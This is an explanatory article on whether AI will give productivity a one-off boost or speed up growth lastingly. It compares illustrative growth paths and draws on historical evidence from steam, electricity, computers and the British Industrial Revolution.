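# AI productivity gains: a one-off rise or the start of faster growth?

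## What separates a one-off productivity gain from an acceleration?

Productivity is the amount an economy produces from the labour, equipment and other resources it uses. Many economists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to raise it, because software that drafts text, writes programs and answers customers lets the same number of people produce more. They disagree about what happens afterwards. Output per hour might rise to a higher level and then grow at its old pace, as it does when a firm replaces a slow machine with a fast one. Or it might continue to grow faster than before, because the technology keeps improving or speeds up the research behind later improvements. The two paths differ little over a few years, but over thirty years output per hour could double on the first and rise more than sevenfold on the second.

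### How economists measure productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. A bakery whose ten staff make 1,000 loaves in an hour produces 100 loaves per hour worked. If the owner buys another oven and the same staff bake 1,200 loaves in an hour, labour productivity rises by a fifth without any new discovery. Economists call this capital deepening, an increase in equipment, software or structures per hour worked. If the bakers instead reorganise the kitchen and make 1,200 loaves with the original ovens and the same hours, total factor productivity (TFP) rises. TFP is output relative to labour and capital combined, and it is the usual measure of technical progress.

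A standard formula ties the three together. Write output as Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is hours worked, A is TFP and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Dividing by hours and taking growth rates gives:

growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + α × growth of capital per hour

Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put capital's share of income in developed countries at about one third. With that share, a 3 percent rise in capital per hour worked raises labour productivity by about 1 percent. A wave of spending on data centres can therefore raise labour productivity even if total factor productivity does not change.

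Capital deepening alone cannot sustain growth for long, at least while machines still need people to work with them. Each extra oven per baker adds fewer loaves than the last. In the formula above, growth from capital alone slows towards zero. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines replace people less easily than the formula assumes, output per person has an upper limit. The result changes if machines can do nearly all the work themselves, which is why economists who study very capable AI give that case so much attention.

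### Three paths from the same start

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimates that output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. The arithmetic below uses 2 percent as the old growth rate of output per hour, with a starting level of 1. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

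Path A is a one-off gain, or level effect. AI adds 10 percent to the level of output per hour, spread evenly over ten years, so growth runs at about 3 percent while the gain arrives and then returns to 2 percent. Path B is a lasting rise in growth, or growth effect. Growth also runs at about 3 percent for the first ten years, but then it stays there. Path C is an acceleration. The growth rate keeps climbing, doubling every ten years from 2 percent at the start to 4 percent after a decade and 8 percent after two.

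| Output per hour (start = 1) | Path A: one-off gain | Path B: lasting rise in growth | Path C: acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 5 years | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.13 |
| After 10 years | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1.33 |
| After 20 years | 1.63 | 1.80 | 2.38 |
| After 30 years | 1.99 | 2.41 | 7.54 |
| Growth rate in year 30 | 2% | 3% | 16% |

Paths A and B are identical for the first ten years, so no one could tell them apart during that time, even with perfect data. Path C trails both at year five because its growth starts at 2 percent and climbs slowly, so a weak early showing is not evidence against an acceleration. At year ten all three are near 1.34, but C is growing at 4 percent. Twenty years later, C is almost four times as high as A.

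A one-off gain lasts, but the extra growth that produces it is temporary. Without AI, thirty years of growth at 2 percent would bring output per hour to 1.81, and path A stays 10 percent above that line in every later year.

Growth on path B stops accelerating once it settles at its new rate, just as a car stops accelerating once it has gone from 50 to 75 kilometres an hour and holds that speed. In ordinary speech, people would still say that growth has accelerated, because it is faster than it used to be. The distinction matters because paths B and C need different evidence. Steady growth of 3 percent would support B and count against C.

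Trammell and Korinek make the same distinction and add a more extreme case, a singularity, in which growth speeds up so quickly that output becomes infinite in finite time. They rule this out on physical grounds, and they also rule out endless exponential growth. They think an economy could realistically follow one of these curves only until it reaches a limit, such as land or energy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also treats a literal singularity as impossible and a strong acceleration as possible. The same caution applies to "for good" on path B.

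### Explosive growth

Much of the argument about AI concerns growth far faster than anything in the first decades of these paths. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, had defined "transformative AI" as AI that drives growth in gross world product, the combined output of all countries, to 20 to 30 percent a year, roughly ten times today's rate. Davidson took the top of her range as his threshold and defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year. Output doubles in about 2.6 years at 30 percent growth, compared with 35 years at 2 percent.

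Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, count growth as explosive only if world output in a given year exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes a quick recovery from a disaster. The 30 percent threshold is a convention, since nothing in growth theory changes between 29 and 31 percent. It also applies to total output, which can rise because there are more workers, whereas the three paths show output per hour.

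Explosive growth and acceleration can each occur without the other. Path C accelerates from the first day but would not reach the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth until late in its fourth decade. A burst of automation that tripled world output in four years would exceed that threshold every year, but it would still be a one-off gain if growth then fell back to its old rate. One of Erdil and Besiroglu's three arguments for explosive growth is that rapid automation could cause a surge in output, which they say may be temporary.

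### Which inventions have lasting effects

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as its example of a one-off gain (path A). Productivity grows faster while firms and households are switching to electric light. Once everyone who wants it has it, growth drops back, and output per hour stays at its new level.

They contrast it with the dynamo, an example of a general-purpose technology, which people use across most of the economy, which keeps improving and which prompts further inventions. *Measuring artificial intelligence* (2022) credits the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg with introducing the concept in 1995. The mechanism is a cycle in which firms adopt the technology, then invent products and ways of working that depend on it. Meanwhile, the technology gets better or cheaper, which makes another round of adoption and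 invention worthwhile.

A follow-up article, *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026), finds signs of this cycle in generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. One of its examples of a follow-on invention is ChatGPT, which added a conversational interface to models that people had previously reached through programming tools. As evidence that the underlying technology is improving, the article cites graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. A $349 chip delivered 0.3 teraflops (trillion calculations per second) in 2007, and a $299 chip delivered 15.1 in 2024. The price of a teraflop thus fell from more than $1,100 to about $20.

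However, a general-purpose technology need not make growth faster than it was before. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites work by the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau, who found that growth was lower in the eras of electricity and information technology than in the decades just before each arrived. One possible reason is that the old growth rate already depends on earlier inventions. In the case of AI, Baily and colleagues say that the boost from machine learning and other information technology may be fading, and that generative AI would have to match it just to keep growth where it is. The 2 percent baseline could itself be the result of a long series of one-off gains.

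In the subtitle of their 2025 paper, Baily and colleagues use the microscope to represent another kind of invention, an "invention in the method of invention", which makes research itself cheaper or more effective. They expect such tools to raise productivity growth for a long time, and they conclude that there is "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a tool of this kind. They base this conclusion largely on the features of the technology and on how firms and researchers use it. They cannot yet point to a sustained rise in growth, and they consider a wide range of outcomes plausible, in both size and timing.

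### What "normal" leaves open

People who doubt that AI will transform growth often call it a "normal technology". The phrase comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They claim that the effects of AI, however important, will arrive as fast as people and organisations adopt it, and that people can keep AI under control. They do not mean "normal" dismissively. They also call electricity and the internet normal, and in a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that normal does not mean mundane or predictable.

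Electricity is on almost every list of general-purpose technologies, so a technology can be general-purpose and normal at once. To ask whether AI is normal is therefore to ask several things together:

- How large is the gain in the end?
- How fast does it arrive?
- Does growth stay higher once adoption is complete?
- Do the gains help to produce further gains?

Narayanan and Kapoor are most definite about speed, and expect the economic effects to take decades. They do not claim that the effects must be small. They are sceptical about feedback, and argue in the guide that AI able to improve its own design would still run into bottlenecks outside the system. Slow adoption does not by itself determine long-run growth, since an economy could grow at either 2 or 3 percent a year after a technology has taken forty years to spread.

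A large one-off gain can matter more than a small permanent rise in growth. Suppose AI brought a one-off gain of 50 percent within ten years, five times the gain on path A. Growth would run above 6 percent for a decade and then fall back to 2 percent. Path B, which adds one percentage point to growth each year, would take more than forty years from the start to catch up. The one-off gain would therefore do more for living standards over the next generation, even though only path B changes the growth rate permanently.

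*AI: A Normal Technology?*, a set of course notes from New York University's Stern School of Business, draws the boundary of "normal" elsewhere. It suggests that AI would stop being normal if models began to build their own successors and growth became exponential. The first condition is the question about feedback. The second needs correcting, because growth at a steady 2 percent is already exponential. Growth in Path C is super-exponential, which Davidson defines as growth whose rate increases over time.

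### Why AGI does not settle the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, though definitions vary. In the revised edition of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) require AGI to perform all cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a definition that covers all economically valuable tasks, which would include physical work such as plumbing and surgery.

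The term AGI describes what a system can do, not how many firms use it, what it costs to run, or how it affects growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that some prominent writers believe AGI has already arrived, while its transformative economic effects are still to come, and these two claims are compatible.

"Transformative AI" is defined less consistently. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses it for machines that can do every economically valuable task better than people, but Cotra defines it by the growth that AI causes. On her definition, transformative AI necessarily brings very fast growth, and the open question is whether anyone will build AI that meets the definition.

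### Two tests

Two questions help distinguish the three paths. Does the growth rate stay higher after adoption is complete? And does the gain help produce the next one? Size and speed are the easiest things to observe about a new technology, but neither distinguishes the paths.

Judging whether AI's effect on growth persists requires comparing actual growth with the growth the economy would have had without AI. If older technologies are contributing less and less, AI could add a full percentage point to growth every year while the published growth rate stayed at 2 percent.

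Feedback, in which one productivity gain helps produce the next, could turn a higher growth rate into a rising one. Software that halves the time a lawyer needs for a contract raises output as lawyers adopt it, but if nothing else follows, its effect on growth ends once they all use it. Software that helps engineers design a cheaper chip, on which better software then runs, contributes to the next gain. Such feedback still does not guarantee an acceleration. If each round adds half as much as the one before, a first gain of 10 percent leads to a one-off total gain of a little over 20 percent.

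## What did steam, electricity and computers do to productivity growth?

Steam power, electricity and computers are the general-purpose technologies that economists most often compare with AI. All three raised productivity growth, but only long after their invention. At its peak, steam added about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth in Britain. In the United States, electricity added about 1 point a year at its peak and computers about 1.8.

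The estimates for steam and electricity in the table below are by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts. Those for steam come from *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), and those for electricity from *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001). Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, produced the estimates for computers, which Crafts rearranged for comparison.

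| | Steam (Britain) | Electricity (US) | Computers (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Watt's engine, 1769 | Generation of current, 1830s; commercial lighting, 1879 | Electronic computer, 1940s |
| Wide use | 1830s to 1870s | 1920s, in factories | 1980s and 1990s |
| Points added to annual growth before the peak | 0.01 (1760–1800), 0.02 (1800–30), 0.20 (1830–50) | about 0.35 (1899–1919) | 0.68 (1974–90), 0.87 (1991–95) |
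| Points added at the peak | 0.41 (1850–70) | 0.98 (1919–29) | 1.79 (1996–2001) |
| Length of the boost | At least 80 years | One to two decades | About a decade |

### How economists credit growth to one technology

Growth accounting divides a growth rate into the parts that labour, capital and TFP account for. To work out the part due to a single technology, economists add up two amounts:

contribution = (share of national income earned by the technology's owners × growth of the technology per worker) + (size of the industry that supplies it, relative to the economy × TFP growth in that industry)

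A technology can spread quickly for decades and barely raise national productivity growth, because it starts as a small part of the economy. Steam horsepower per worker in Britain grew by 3.9 percent a year both between 1800 and 1830 and between 1870 and 1910. In the earlier period, income from steam engines was only 0.4 percent of national income, so the extra horsepower added 0.02 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. In the later period it was 2.2 percent, and the same growth in horsepower added 0.09 percentage points.

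The formula leaves out gains that go to neither the owners nor the makers of the equipment. If a manufacturer rearranges a factory around electric motors and gets more output from the same workers and machines, the factory's TFP rises. Economists call such gains spillovers and must either estimate them separately or leave them in the unexplained part of TFP.

Growth accounting also doesn't show how much slower growth would have been without the technology. British investors who bought steam engines could have spent the money on water wheels or canals instead, and some of the growth would have come anyway.

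### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 steam supplied only as much power to the British economy as water did, about 165,000 horsepower each. Steam engines made up only about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock at the time. Crafts cites an estimate by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine.

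Early steam engines burned too much coal, so mill owners who stayed with water power in the 1820s were making a sensible choice. The Newcomen engine used about 30 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. Watt's improvements cut this to 12.5 pounds. High-pressure engines needed only 5 pounds, but they also needed stronger boilers, and textile mills had no economical version until the early 1840s. The annual cost of one horsepower in a Lancashire mill was about £20 in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

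Cheaper steam also made new uses practical. The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in British railways equalled 30 percent of a year's GDP. Railways supplied 0.26 of the 0.41 points that steam added to annual growth between 1850 and 1870. After 1870 their contribution dropped to 0.07 points as construction slowed. Steamships and factory engines made up much of the difference, so steam's total contribution fell only to 0.31 points a year. Early steamships had carried so much coal that they had little room for cargo, and voyages from Britain to the Far East became economical only by the 1890s.

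Compounded over 150 years, the rates in the table imply that steam raised British output per worker by about 29 percent, nearly all of it after 1830. Steam was still adding to growth in 1910, when Crafts's estimates end, so the boost lasted at least 80 years.

Some theorists of general-purpose technologies expected a more abrupt ending. They argued that growth slows when one technology is exhausted and its successor is still immature, and they cited Britain between steam and electricity as an example. Crafts disagrees. He estimates that steam's contribution to annual TFP growth fell by well under 0.1 percentage points after 1870, too little to cause a national slowdown. Overall British TFP growth rose from 0.3 percent a year in 1780–1831 to 0.75 percent in 1831–73, and was still 0.75 percent in 1873–99. Someone looking only at those seventy years would have seen a lasting rise in growth (path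 B). Steam contributed to that rise but was too small to account for most of it.

### Electricity

The delay before electricity raised growth depends on the starting point. In *The AI Moment?* (2026), Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, counts nearly 100 years from the experiments of Michael Faraday and Joseph Henry in the 1830s. The economic historian Paul David counted about 40 years from the first commercial power stations. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), he used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised measured productivity much.

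Much of the delay came from the way factories worked. Warren Devine described the change from steam to electric power in a 1983 article, "From Shafts to Wires". In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The shaft determined where machines could stand, and it had to keep turning even if only a few of them were in use. Many factory owners first used an electric motor just to turn the old shaft. This saved some fuel but left the building and the order of work unchanged.

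The larger gain came when manufacturers put a separate motor on each machine, an arrangement called unit drive. It began to spread in the 1900s and transformed factories in the 1920s. Managers could place machines in the order the work moved, run each one only when needed, and put up lighter buildings that didn't have to support heavy shafts. Workers had to learn new routines, and many of the savings required a new or rebuilt factory.

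The timing fits the productivity record. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that TFP in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929.

Crafts estimates that electricity added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth over 1899–1929 and 0.98 points in the 1920s, which implies about 0.35 points in the first two decades. Spillovers from unit drive account for 0.7 of the 0.98 points. He derived that figure from the work of Paul David and Gavin Wright, who compared industries and found that TFP growth had risen more in those that adopted unit drive more widely. Their results implied that unit drive added 2.4 points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing. Manufacturing was about 30 percent of the economy, so this added roughly 0.7 points to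 growth in the whole economy.

The estimate for the 1920s therefore depends heavily on one comparison across industries. The industries that adopted unit drive fastest may have been modernising in other ways, which would make the figure too high. It could also be too low, because Crafts assumed no spillovers outside manufacturing, and offices may have reorganised around electric light and machines. Without any spillovers, electricity's contribution in the 1920s falls to about 0.3 points.

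*The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) later replaced the productivity data behind these calculations with new estimates for 38 industries. It finds that American TFP growth between 1899 and 1941 was slower than economists had believed and came from a broad range of industries. Growth that broad is hard to attribute to electric motors in factories alone.

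How long the boost lasted is less clear. Daly describes 1920 to 1940 as an era of strong productivity gains, but Crafts's estimates for electricity end in 1929, so they cannot show when its contribution faded. ITIF (2018), a technology-policy think tank, cites a study that attributes 30 percent of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 to electricity and the internal combustion engine combined.

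### Computers

Electronic computers date from the 1940s, and large American companies were using them by the 1960s. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow, whose work in the 1950s made growth accounting famous, remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists called this the Solow paradox and spent years trying to explain it.

Crafts thinks there was little to explain in Solow's remark, and that the real puzzle is why economists had expected so much from computers so soon. Oliner and Sichel estimate that computer hardware, software and communications equipment together contributed 0.68 points a year in 1974–90, when American labour productivity was growing by only 1.36 percent a year. These technologies therefore already accounted for half of productivity growth when Solow made his remark, and they were adding more each year than steam ever had.

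Labour productivity growth rose from 1.54 percent a year in 1991–95 to 2.43 percent in 1996–2001, an increase of 0.89 points. The contribution of computers rose by 0.92 points between the same periods, enough to account for the whole increase. Computers contributed 1.79 points in the later period. Slightly more than half of that came from businesses buying more equipment and software, and the rest came from rising efficiency in the industries that made them.

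Daly, who began her career at the San Francisco Fed in the mid-1990s, recalls that retailers and wholesalers used inventory systems to keep less stock in warehouses, and that trucking companies used satellite positioning to cut the distance their lorries drove empty. She saw firms redesigning whole processes around computers, much as manufacturers had redesigned factories around electric motors. She also notes that deregulation, globalisation and stable food and energy prices helped the economy in those years.

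That reorganisation is harder to find in the national figures. In 2001, Crafts reported that TFP growth outside the computer-making industries added 1.13 points a year in 1996–2000, up from 0.51 points in 1974–95. This looked like a spillover of the kind seen in the 1920s. In 2004 he used estimates that extended to 2001 and attributed more of the efficiency gains to the makers of computers and chips. These put the contribution from the rest of the economy at only 0.47 points a year in 1996–2001, less than in the early 1990s. There is no clear equivalent of unit drive for computers, at least in these data.

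The surge ended in about 2004, when growth in American output per hour fell back to roughly its pace before 1995. Computers kept improving and people kept finding new uses for them, but a technology's contribution to growth depends on how fast its use is increasing. The stock of computer hardware in American businesses grew by about 36 percent a year in 1996–2000. Income from hardware was 1.8 percent of national income, so this increase added 0.65 percentage points a year to economic growth. If the stock had grown by only 17.5 percent a year, its pace in the early 1990s, it would have added about half as much, even though firms would still have had more computers every year.

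Crafts (2010) estimates in *The Contribution of New Technology to Economic Growth* that by 2006 computers had raised American labour productivity by about as much as steam had raised British labour productivity between 1760 and 1910, but over a shorter period.

### Two percent a year for 150 years

These rises and falls in productivity growth barely show in the long record of American incomes. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) plots average income per person since the late nineteenth century on a scale where steady growth appears as a straight line. The line rises by 2.0 percent a year, which multiplies income almost twentyfold over 150 years. Income per person also depends on how many people work and for how many hours, so it need not follow output per hour in every decade. Even so, neither electricity nor computers moved the United States to a permanently higher growth rate.

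Jones, an economist at Stanford, reads this record in two ways. The first is that automation does not speed up growth. Americans adopted electricity, engines, semiconductors, the internet and smartphones, and growth stayed at 2 percent throughout. On this reading, there is little reason to expect AI to speed it up. The second is that growth would have slowed without these inventions, because each arrived as the gains from older ones were running out. AI might then be the latest invention to keep growth from falling, a possibility Jones calls pessimistic.

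The two readings fit the same straight line, but they imply different growth rates without new technologies. Growth accounting offers some evidence. Crafts attributes 47 percent of the growth in American GDP per person in 1919–29 to electricity. Without that contribution, growth would have been about 1.1 percent a year instead of 2.1 percent. He attributes 56 percent of growth in 1996–2000 to computers, without which growth would have been 1.4 percent a year instead of 3.3 percent. If these figures are even roughly right, growth in both periods would have been well below 2 percent without the new technology.

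The economic historian Robert Fogel would have objected to this subtraction. In his 1964 study of American railroads, he argued that no single innovation was vital to growth in the nineteenth century. Without railroads, Americans would have moved more freight by water, and investors would have earned a normal return on something else. He would therefore have counted only the efficiency gains from a new technology, not the capital invested in it.

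By that stricter rule, the contribution of steam in 1850–70 falls from 0.41 to 0.21 points a year, and that of computers in 1996–2001 from 1.79 to 0.77. Electricity's contribution in the 1920s falls only from 0.98 to about 0.75, because most of it was a spillover. These are still large amounts for an economy growing at about 2 percent, so the evidence suggests that growth would have slowed without these technologies, at least in those years. It cannot rule out that engineers without electric motors or microchips would have invented something of comparable value.

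The steady 2 percent growth is therefore weak evidence that AI will have little effect. AI might contribute as much as electricity did in the 1920s and still only make up for the fading contributions of older technologies. Jones himself expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Three cases are very few, and economists chose them because they turned out to matter, so the table omits inventions that raised similar hopes and then disappointed. One of the three also comes from a different country and century than the other two.

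The estimates are not fully comparable either. Only the electricity estimates include spillovers. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine with twice the power at the same price counts as a large price cut. No one has comparable price data for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts calculates that this adjustment adds a little under 0.2 percentage points a year to the contribution of computers. Without it, their contribution before 1995 looks much like that of electricity in 1899–1929. For electricity, he also had to apply income shares based on 1925 data to the whole period, which overstates its early contribution.

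The formula can give misleading results because it assumes that businesses can substitute machines for workers fairly easily. With that assumption, American TFP grew by only 0.24 percent a year between 1835 and 1890. If substitution was in fact difficult, as the economic historians Moses Abramovitz and Paul David believed, Crafts calculates that TFP grew by 0.9 percent a year. Estimates of technical progress in the age of steam can therefore differ almost fourfold from the same data on output, workers and machines.

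AI is also spreading faster than steam or electricity did. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and by the end of 2025 half of American workers had used AI at work, though only 13 percent used it daily, according to a Gallup survey cited by Baily and colleagues. In *Growth accounting in economic history*, Crafts and Woltjer (2021) conclude that general-purpose technologies usually take a long time to affect growth, with computers the notable exception. Crafts suggests that societies have become better at exploiting new technologies because of more education, better science, stronger capital markets and public support for research.

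However, people can adopt a tool long before they reorganise their work around it. Daly gives the example of banks that use AI to review documents and check loan applications. This saves time, but the steps stay the same, as they did in factories where an electric motor turned the old shaft. She also traces AI back to research in the 1930s to 1950s, and by that count AI has already had a delay as long as steam's. If the count starts with ChatGPT, which is not yet four years old, the history of the other three technologies suggests that AI would have had little effect on national productivity so far.

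Baily and colleagues and an IMF (2025) article suggest that AI may also be a new method of invention. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that a new method of invention was the essence of the first Industrial Revolution, and that it raised the rate of technological progress only in the long run. Growth accounting would largely miss such an effect. If researchers used AI to discover a better battery, growth accounting would attribute the resulting growth to the makers and users of batteries.

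## What kind of acceleration was the Industrial Revolution?

The Industrial Revolution raised growth permanently, but slowly. Output per person in Britain grew by about 0.2 percent a year before 1760, 0.4 percent between 1760 and 1830, and 1.2 percent between 1830 and 1870. Growth in the richest economies later reached about 2 percent a year and stayed there. Britain therefore followed something like path C for more than a century, though growth was very low, before the leading economies settled on path B.

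The table's figures for output per person and population come from *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870* (Broadberry and van Leeuwen, 2010), which produced the first annual GDP figures for the period. The TFP figures come from *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) for the years before 1800 and from *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) for the years after 1770.

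| Growth in Britain, percent a year | Before 1760 | 1760–1830 | After 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 0.2 (1700–60) | 0.4 | 1.2 (1830–70) |
| TFP | 0.2 (England, 1600–1800) | 0.35 (1770–1830) | 0.64 (1830–60) |
| Population | 0.3 (1700–60) | 1.1 | 1.2 (1830–70) |

Growth in output per person did not rise steadily. It reached 0.56 percent a year in 1780–1801, then fell to 0.42 percent in 1801–30. An observer in 1830 could have concluded that the effect of the great inventions was already fading.

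### Why the estimates fell

Economic historians once thought the change was much more sudden. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that British labour productivity grew by 1.3 percent a year between 1800 and 1830. Crafts now puts the figure at 0.31 percent.

Part of the error came from treating the most dynamic industries as typical. The standard index of industrial output, by Walther Hoffmann, covered only 56 percent of industry. Hoffmann scaled up his available series to represent the rest, which roughly doubled the weight of cotton and iron, the two fastest-growing branches. For services, Deane and Cole used a price index that made commerce appear to grow implausibly fast. Crafts and Knick Harley corrected these and other problems from the early 1980s. Their 1992 estimate of total GDP growth was 1.9 percent a year for 1801–30, and Broadberry and van Leeuwen later estimated 1.7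 percent. The population was growing by more than 1.4 percent a year, so output per person grew slowly.

Textiles, metals and machine-making, the industries most people associate with the period, employed only 13.4 percent of British workers even in 1851. In *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, Crafts (2021) concludes from the later research that growth accelerated gradually, with no "take-off".

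English incomes had also grown at similar rates before the Industrial Revolution. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, reports that output per person grew by 0.76 percent a year in the half-century after the Black Death and 0.82 percent in the late seventeenth century, compared with 0.74 percent in the first half of the nineteenth. The population was shrinking in the two earlier periods, which left more land and equipment for each person, whereas in the nineteenth-century period it was rising by 1.3 percent a year.

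Broadberry also argues that historians had underestimated how much the Industrial Revolution owed to rarer and milder contractions, and overestimated how much it owed to faster growth. An economy that grows by 2 percent in good years and shrinks by 2 percent in equally frequent bad years stays about the same size. If the bad years become rarer, average growth rises even if the good years are no better.

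### When productivity growth began

Bouscasse and colleagues date the start of productivity growth to about 1600, well before the steam engine. They rely mainly on the wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population. When land is fixed, more workers mean lower wages, because each has less land to work with. Repeated plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more.

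During the seventeenth century the old relationship between population and wages broke down, and England began to support more people at a given wage. The three economists estimate from the size of this shift that productivity grew by about 2 percent per decade between 1600 and 1800 and 5 percent per decade between 1810 and 1860. This growth began before the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution of 1688, so the political reforms of those years cannot have started it. The economists suggest looking at earlier developments, such as printing, literacy and foreign trade.

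The growth accounts that Broadberry reports also show sustained TFP growth beginning in the seventeenth century. However, they show TFP growth hardly speeding up later, from 0.31 percent a year between the 1690s and the 1830s to 0.36 percent between the 1830s and the 1860s. In these accounts, nearly all the extra growth in output per person after 1830 came from more capital, education and other inputs per person. Economists therefore agree more closely on how fast British output grew than on why it grew.

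Growth remained above its old rate after 1870, though unevenly. British output per person grew by 0.8 percent a year in 1870–1913 and by 2.4 percent in 1950–73, but by only 0.3 percent in 2007–18. Newer estimates by Crafts, which count improvements in workers' skills as an input, put TFP growth in 1873–1913 at 0.1 percent a year, compared with 0.75 percent in his earlier work on steam. The newer estimates imply that output per hour kept rising mostly because workers were better trained and had more capital.

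### Engels' pause

Wages rose even more slowly than output. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. Over the sixty years after 1840, wages rose by 123 percent and output per worker by 90 percent.

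Allen attributes the pause to a shortage of capital. New technology increased the demand for machines and buildings, so their owners earned higher profits. The rate of profit rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Property owners, who did most of the saving in his model, invested part of these profits. Once investment had caught up with what the new technology required, wages began to rise along with output.

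Crafts disputes the size of the pause. He calculates that Allen's own method gives a 39 percent rise in output per worker, not 46 percent. With newer data, he finds that output per worker rose by 44 percent between 1770 and 1840, while what workers could buy with their earnings rose by 27 percent. By 1850 the gap between the two had nearly closed.

The two economists disagree more sharply about labour's share of national income. Allen estimates that it fell from 56 percent in 1800 to 44 percent in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose slightly, to 60 percent. Their results differ because Crafts adjusts wages for the prices of everything Britain produced, including cotton cloth for export, which was getting cheaper quickly. Allen had to use workers' living costs because no one had yet estimated the broader price index. The broader index is the right one for calculating labour's share,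 and it shows that the owners of capital gained mainly at the expense of landowners. Wages adjusted for living costs are still the right measure of what workers could afford, and they lagged behind output for several decades. Some other wage series show larger gains, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them.

Some workers fared much worse than the average. Mechanised spinning at first gave handloom weavers more work, and their weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805. As the power loom then replaced them, their pay fell back to 75 pence by 1830, and their numbers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

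### The escape from population-limited growth

Bouscasse and colleagues instead attribute the slow growth of wages to rapid population growth. In the economy Thomas Malthus described in 1798, higher incomes lead to more births and fewer deaths. The larger population shares the same land, so wages fall again. A one-off gain in productivity therefore increases the population but does not make people richer in the long run.

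Even a lasting rise in productivity growth raises wages only once in such a world. In the three economists' model, the long-run wage is:

long-run real wage = wage without productivity growth × e^(μ / (α × γ))

Here μ is productivity growth per decade, α is the importance of land in production and γ measures how strongly population growth responds to income. With their estimates for England before industrialisation (α = 0.49, γ = 0.09), productivity growth of 3 percent per decade eventually doubles the wage, and growth of 6 percent quadruples it. The wage then stops rising because population growth offsets any further productivity gains.

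A fall in α raises this ceiling steeply. If land becomes half as important, the long-run wage rises about fourfold when productivity grows 3 percent per decade, and about sixteenfold when it grows 6 percent. In England, land's importance fell by nearly half between 1760 and 1860, by the same economists' main estimate. Coal needs little land, whereas horses need pasture and firewood needs forests. Coal's share of the energy used in England and Wales rose from about half in 1700 to 92 percent in 1850, while total energy use grew almost elevenfold.

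This change also affects how large the acceleration in productivity appears. For the same output and wages, the model estimates that productivity grew by 16 percent per decade after 1800 if land's importance stayed constant, but by 5 percent if it fell. In the second case, the model attributes the rest of the growth to the economy's declining dependence on land.

The British population grew by 1.13 percent a year between 1770 and 1820. Crafts cites estimates that the earlier economy could have sustained a little under 0.5 percent without a fall in wages. If the earlier relationship between population and wages had held, the extra people would have cut real wages by about 25 percent. Real wages rose by 12 percent instead, so the slow wage growth known as Engels' pause looks less like a failure of the new technology. In the late nineteenth century, richer families began to have fewer children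 instead of more, so population growth no longer absorbed the gains.

### Invention that did not fizzle out

Productivity also had to keep growing. Ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch Republic had long periods of rising prosperity that eventually ended. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that the Industrial Revolution was distinctive because innovation did not run into diminishing returns. Inventors tested what worked, often with fairly primitive scientific methods, and shared results that others could build on.

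In patent records from 1702 to 1841, half of the most important patents (the top 0.5 percent) dated from 1794 or earlier, but half of all patents came after 1823. The famous breakthroughs came first, followed by a much larger number of small improvements. Crafts links these improvements to the faster TFP growth after 1830. They also help to explain why steam, which added only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth in 1800–30, mattered much more later.

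### One accelerating curve or a few separate regimes?

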